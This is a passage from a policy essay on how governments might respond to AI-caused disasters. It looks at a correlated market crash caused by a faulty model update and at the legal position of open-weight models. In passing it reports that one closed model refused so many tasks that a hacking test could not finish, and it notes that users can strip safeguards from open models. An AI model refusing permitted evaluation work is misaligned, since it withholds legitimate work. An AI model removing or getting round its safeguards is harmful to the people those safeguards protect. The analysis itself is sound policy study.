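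The claim would be more likely to fail if one model caused simultaneous losses at firms that had all followed the rules. Suppose 11 banks and fund managers use the same model to read legal documents, and the developer updates it one Sunday without telling them. On Monday the model misreads a common clause in bank bonds as a sign of default, and the firms' agents sell the bonds. Exchanges halt trading, but prices fall again after each pause because the agents consult the same model. By Wednesday a healthy bank can no longer borrow, and thousands of employers that bank there cannot pay their staff.

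Each of the 11 firms had tested the previous version and kept within its trading limits, so none of them resembles Knight Capital. Regulators could require firms to keep a second model in reserve, but that would not stop the developer from releasing another faulty update. The unpaid workers would also make this a political problem, unlike the hedge-fund losses of 2007.

If only two firms had trusted the update and the other nine had caught the error, blame would shift back to the financial firms. Investigators might also fail to trace the disruption to the AI model. European firms already have to report which algorithm made a trading decision, but a report may name only the firm's own program and not the model that program used. Investigators would have to compare the firms' logs and obtain the developer's records, and by then a government might already have blamed speculators.

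The remedy would depend on the country. British and EU regulators could designate the developer as a critical supplier and require it to warn banks before changing a model, but this duty would cover only its financial customers. American bank regulators have a narrower power under a 1962 law to examine companies that do bookkeeping and similar work for banks, and they could try to apply it to a model.

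Congress has a stronger measure available in the AI Kill Switch Act, and a crash could easily exceed the bill's $100 million damage threshold. Knight Capital lost more than four times that amount in 45 minutes. The bill was probably not written with share trading in mind, and a developer could argue that much of the money had moved to other traders, though that argument would not apply to lost wages.

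## A disaster traced to an open-weight model

Under the AI Kill Switch Act, officials could order a shutdown only if a company was able to carry it out. Nobody can shut down an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. Anyone can then run or change a copy on their own computers. After a disaster involving such a model, investigators would have less evidence and lawmakers would have fewer effective remedies.

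### What changes when the weights are public

OpenAI's staff could flag the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages because she sent them to OpenAI's computers. A gang that runs an open model on its own server sends the developer nothing to flag. Police would have to find the server before the gang wiped it. They would have a better chance of tracing the model if the gang had rented it from a hosting company, which might keep logs. Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that some open models need specialised hardware while others run on a personal device. The largest models are therefore the most likely to leave records.

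Police who seized a copy of the model could test that exact version as often as they liked, whereas outsiders need the developer's cooperation to study a closed model. The tests could show that the model was able to write the attack code, but not that it had written it.

The lack of logs also protects the developer. Much of the damage to OpenAI in the Raine and Tumbler Ridge cases came from flagged messages. The developer of an open-weight model receives no such warnings, so it can't be accused of ignoring them. Critics could fault it only for publishing the model.

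AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that developers permanently lose control over access to a model when they release its weights, so they can no longer monitor its use, ban users or withdraw it. When the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's two best models in June 2026, the company switched them off for everyone. The next day, as Lawfare recounts, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that no government could have switched off in the same way. Imitators could keep using an open model after an attack, so fear might last longer than after an attack with a closed one.

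Users can also remove an open model's safeguards. The developer can then blame them, but only if the model had safeguards in the first place. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in its tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. The Decoder reported that British and American government testing centres later found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, did not block hacking either.

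Finally, several companies may have changed the model before it causes harm. Anysphere built the coding model in its Cursor product on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If that product wiped a hospital's records, Moonshot could blame Anysphere's changes, Anysphere could blame the original model, and both could blame the hospital. Volunteers in the blame experiments held each party less responsible as the number of parties grew. Companies that modify a model can also fall outside the legal rules for model providers. European Commission guidance from 2025 generally treats a company that modifies a general-purpose model as its new provider only if the change took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, and removing safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that.

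### How long a danger stays closed

Several groups have estimated how far open models trail closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, compared their general ability in May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* gives a later estimate for hacking. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports results from CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre.

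| Source | Ability | Open model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | General | Average of the best since January | 4 |
| AISI, July | Short hacking tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 |
| AISI, July | Attacks on simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July, in The National Law Review | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Epoch AI, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |

It is unclear whether the gap is closing. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in hacking through most of 2025, so open models have since gained ground on its tests. But Epoch's estimate of the gap in general ability was about three months in October 2025 and had grown slightly by May 2026. AISI also treats its result for simulated networks as weaker evidence, because it has only a few of them and a model may get stuck for lack of planning skill rather than hacking skill.

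Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones give a rough date for when a dangerous capability becomes public. Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step network attack in April 2026, so if open models were four to seven months behind, one should have matched it between August and November. Open models seem to be behind that schedule. GLM-5.3 was available by September, and Epoch's estimate puts it level with the closed models of about February or March, just before Mythos. AISI had warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would repeat the Mythos jump.

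Open-weight models can already do harm without matching Mythos. Epoch reported in October that GLM-5.3 had built working attacks from Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

Congress usually works more slowly than this. If a closed model turned out to have a dangerous new ability and Congress took as long to respond as it did after the 737 MAX crashes, an open model would probably have the same ability before the law passed. There seems to be no comparable series of estimates for biology, although SaferAI also found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on biological tasks.

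### Two predictions

If David Sacks's charge of regulatory capture is right, the response to a disaster would restrict open models to the benefit of closed developers. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported in July that other critics shared his view. An open letter defending open weights followed two days later. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, after some delay, OpenAI. The letter's best argument is that closed models are not inherently safe, since outsiders may be unable to see when they fail.

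The stronger reason to expect this outcome after a disaster is political. Closed developers could come to a hearing with records of the requests their models had refused, while the company that made the open model might have no office in the country. Closed developers would also have a commercial interest in a ban, since American models can cost up to 30 times as much per unit of text as Chinese ones, according to *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026).

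The other prediction, that every developer would have to test its models, is supported mostly by people who want it to happen. Dario Amodei wrote in July that Anthropic had never sought a ban on open weights and wanted safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, "open and closed". He also argued that biology may favour attackers, because a model could help turn a virus into a weapon quickly while vaccines take years to distribute. He thinks tests should settle such questions before release. Support also comes from outside the closed developers. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes that American laboratories publish capable models on a regular schedule once the models pass independent risk evaluations, in return for an antitrust exemption that would let the laboratories cooperate on security.

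The best argument for testing models before release is that publishing the weights is irreversible. A regulator can correct a closed model after release, but it can correct an open one only before the developer uploads the weights. A law that let developers release first and report problems later would therefore be much weaker for open models.

The two predictions may describe the same law. Suppose officials ask whether a model could help a beginner attack a power company. A closed developer can answer that it blocks such requests and monitors its customers. An open developer can't rely on either measure, because users can remove the blocks and it has no customers to monitor. Officials applying the same rule to both would approve one model and stop the other, even if the two were equally capable. Sacks could fairly say the law favoured Anthropic, and Amodei that it applied to everyone.

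Developers of open models can leave dangerous material out of the training data, a safeguard that is harder to remove. In 2025 EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, and its collaborators found that a model trained this way resisted extensive attempts to teach it the missing biology, though it could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. If this works for larger models, it could be a cheap fix that lets open models stay available, as foil seals let Tylenol stay on sale. It would be less useful against hacking, because attackers and ordinary programmers need mostly the same knowledge.

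### What governments have done about open models

In July 2024 an agency of the US Commerce Department advised against restricting open weights, in a report that President Biden had requested in his 2023 order on AI. The report found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act. Biden's export rule of January 2025 accordingly restricted exports of the most powerful closed models' weights but exempted open ones. The Trump administration scrapped the rule that May.

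The tests that followed Trump's order of June 2026 have also excluded open models. In August the White House told companies that its voluntary scheme would not cover open-weight models from China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports the same for American open-weight models, but adds that officials may review open models later if their abilities jump. So far the American government has been harder on closed developers, whose models it has tested and briefly restricted, partly because those developers control access to their models. This is evidence against Sacks's prediction, but it comes from a period in which no disaster had been traced to an open model.

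The 2024 advice also no longer describes the risk accurately, because the best open models are now better at hacking than any were then. CAISI, part of the same department, judged in 2026 that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model at hacking when Z.ai released it, though well behind the strongest closed American models.

California's SB 1047 covered open and closed models alike, but the debate over it centered on open source. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down any model that cost more than $100 million to train. Open-source supporters objected that nobody can shut down copies on other people's computers. Legislators then limited the duty to copies the developer controls, and made any company that spent more than $10 million on further training responsible for the resulting model. Critics still objected that a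 developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of enabling mass harm, even if somebody else would have to modify it first. Meta, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the AI scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill, but so did OpenAI, which sold closed models.

Newsom's veto message instead objected that the bill judged models by size and cost rather than by whether people used them in risky settings. The episode still suggests that open-source groups would resist a general testing duty as strongly as a ban. A disaster might weaken that opposition, and a bill limited to testing would give opponents less to object to than SB 1047 did.

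The EU's AI Act spares developers who publish their weights under a free and open licence from some paperwork, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators. The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk. Developers of those models have the same testing and reporting duties whether or not they publish the weights. The Act is the existing law closest to Amodei's proposal.

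The EU Act's threshold of 10^25 operations may be too high to cover the open-weight models that matter here. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, and that DeepSeek-V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7 took a little over 4 × 10^24 each. All three fall below the threshold, although the Commission can designate a smaller model. Kimi K2.5 would have needed about 17 times as much computation to reach the 10^26 threshold in California's law and the FRONTIER Act. Newer open models may be larger, but a developer that trains efficiently can build a model close to the frontier that doesn't meet the legal definition of a frontier model. To cover such models, lawmakers would have to lower the thresholds or define models by what they can do, as the June order does.

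### Why nationality may matter more than openness

The clearest restrictions on an open model so far concerned where it came from. After the Chinese company DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked its app, and Australia, Taiwan and some American states, including Texas, barred it from government devices. TechRadar's *New bill could see DeepSeek and Chinese AI models banned* also lists bans by the US Navy, the Commerce Department and Microsoft. Officials mostly feared that the app would send data to China. Microsoft still offered DeepSeek's model to its cloud customers, since a copy running on Microsoft's servers does not need to send anything to DeepSeek.

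Congress has since gone from targeting one company to targeting a whole country. The No Adversarial AI Act, a June 2025 bill, proposed a public list of models from foreign adversaries, according to The Star's *China-tied AI tools like DeepSeek face US federal ban over 'threat'* (2025). The China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670), which Josh Gottheimer and the New York Republican Nick LaLota introduced on 1 October 2026, specifically targets open weights. MeriTalk reports that it would bar Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies buying software that relies on them. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* mentions a federal website that used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations, so the problem is real. But the bill would not cover an identical model from an American developer.

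In November two Republican committee chairmen went further. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, they called for a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and high-risk infrastructure, and for stronger American alternatives. They worried about dependence on China and hidden security flaws, and saw more open models as part of the solution. Meanwhile, the administration was considering only whether to make companies disclose their use of Chinese models.

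Lawmakers also have more tools against foreign products than against open-weight models. *Managing the Risks of China’s Access to U.S. Data* (Harrell, 2025) describes the powers Washington has built up over a decade to restrict Chinese software and connected devices, including port cranes, cars and drones. No comparable body of law covers the publication of model weights.

Suppose a criminal gang uses an open model to help black out a city. If the model is Kimi, Congress can blame China, and it has the FIREWALL Act or a wider version of it ready to pass. American developers of closed models would then lose cheap competitors without taking on any duties. If the model is Meta's Muse Glimmer, Congress has no foreign government to blame. It can question Meta's staff and demand its test records, and victims can sue Meta, which can afford to pay damages. A testing duty therefore becomes much more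 likely.

A ban on Chinese models would still be expensive. Uren reports that in August 2026 about 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Companies that depend on these models would lobby against a ban, as the signatories of the July letter did when they feared one. Lawmakers would find it easier to limit the ban to government and infrastructure, as the two chairmen proposed.

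### What a national rule cannot do

None of these measures would stop an attacker from using a published model. A rule on government devices does not bind a ransomware gang, and Tech Policy Press quotes the reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread worldwide within minutes. The article compares this to the argument that only outlaws will have guns if guns are outlawed. The comparison is fair up to a point, since a ban could make a model harder for careless or casual offenders to obtain, but copying a file is much easier than smuggling a gun.

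A government can still regulate companies that help people use a model. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Truth on the Market, 2026) argues that firms providing access are often best placed to act. Websites could remove a dangerous model from their catalogues, and cloud companies could check who is renting the powerful computers needed to run it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) likewise argues that controls can work only at the right chokepoints. Rules on hosts and cloud companies would be application rules, and they would do little about small models that run on a laptop or about servers abroad.

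Other countries would also keep using the models. In September, Lawfare described how Malaysia and others value Chinese open models because they can control them. With the June order, these countries had seen Washington cut foreigners off from an American model overnight.

Only Beijing can make a Chinese developer test a model before publishing it. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that in July Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open weights. Such limits could protect Chinese technology without making it safer. Graham Webster of Stanford University, cited in The Next Web, says China's rules are more concerned with political content and social stability than with catastrophic misuse. A disaster in the United States might not change that, but Beijing would have a stronger reason to act if the same model had caused blackouts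 in Chinese cities.
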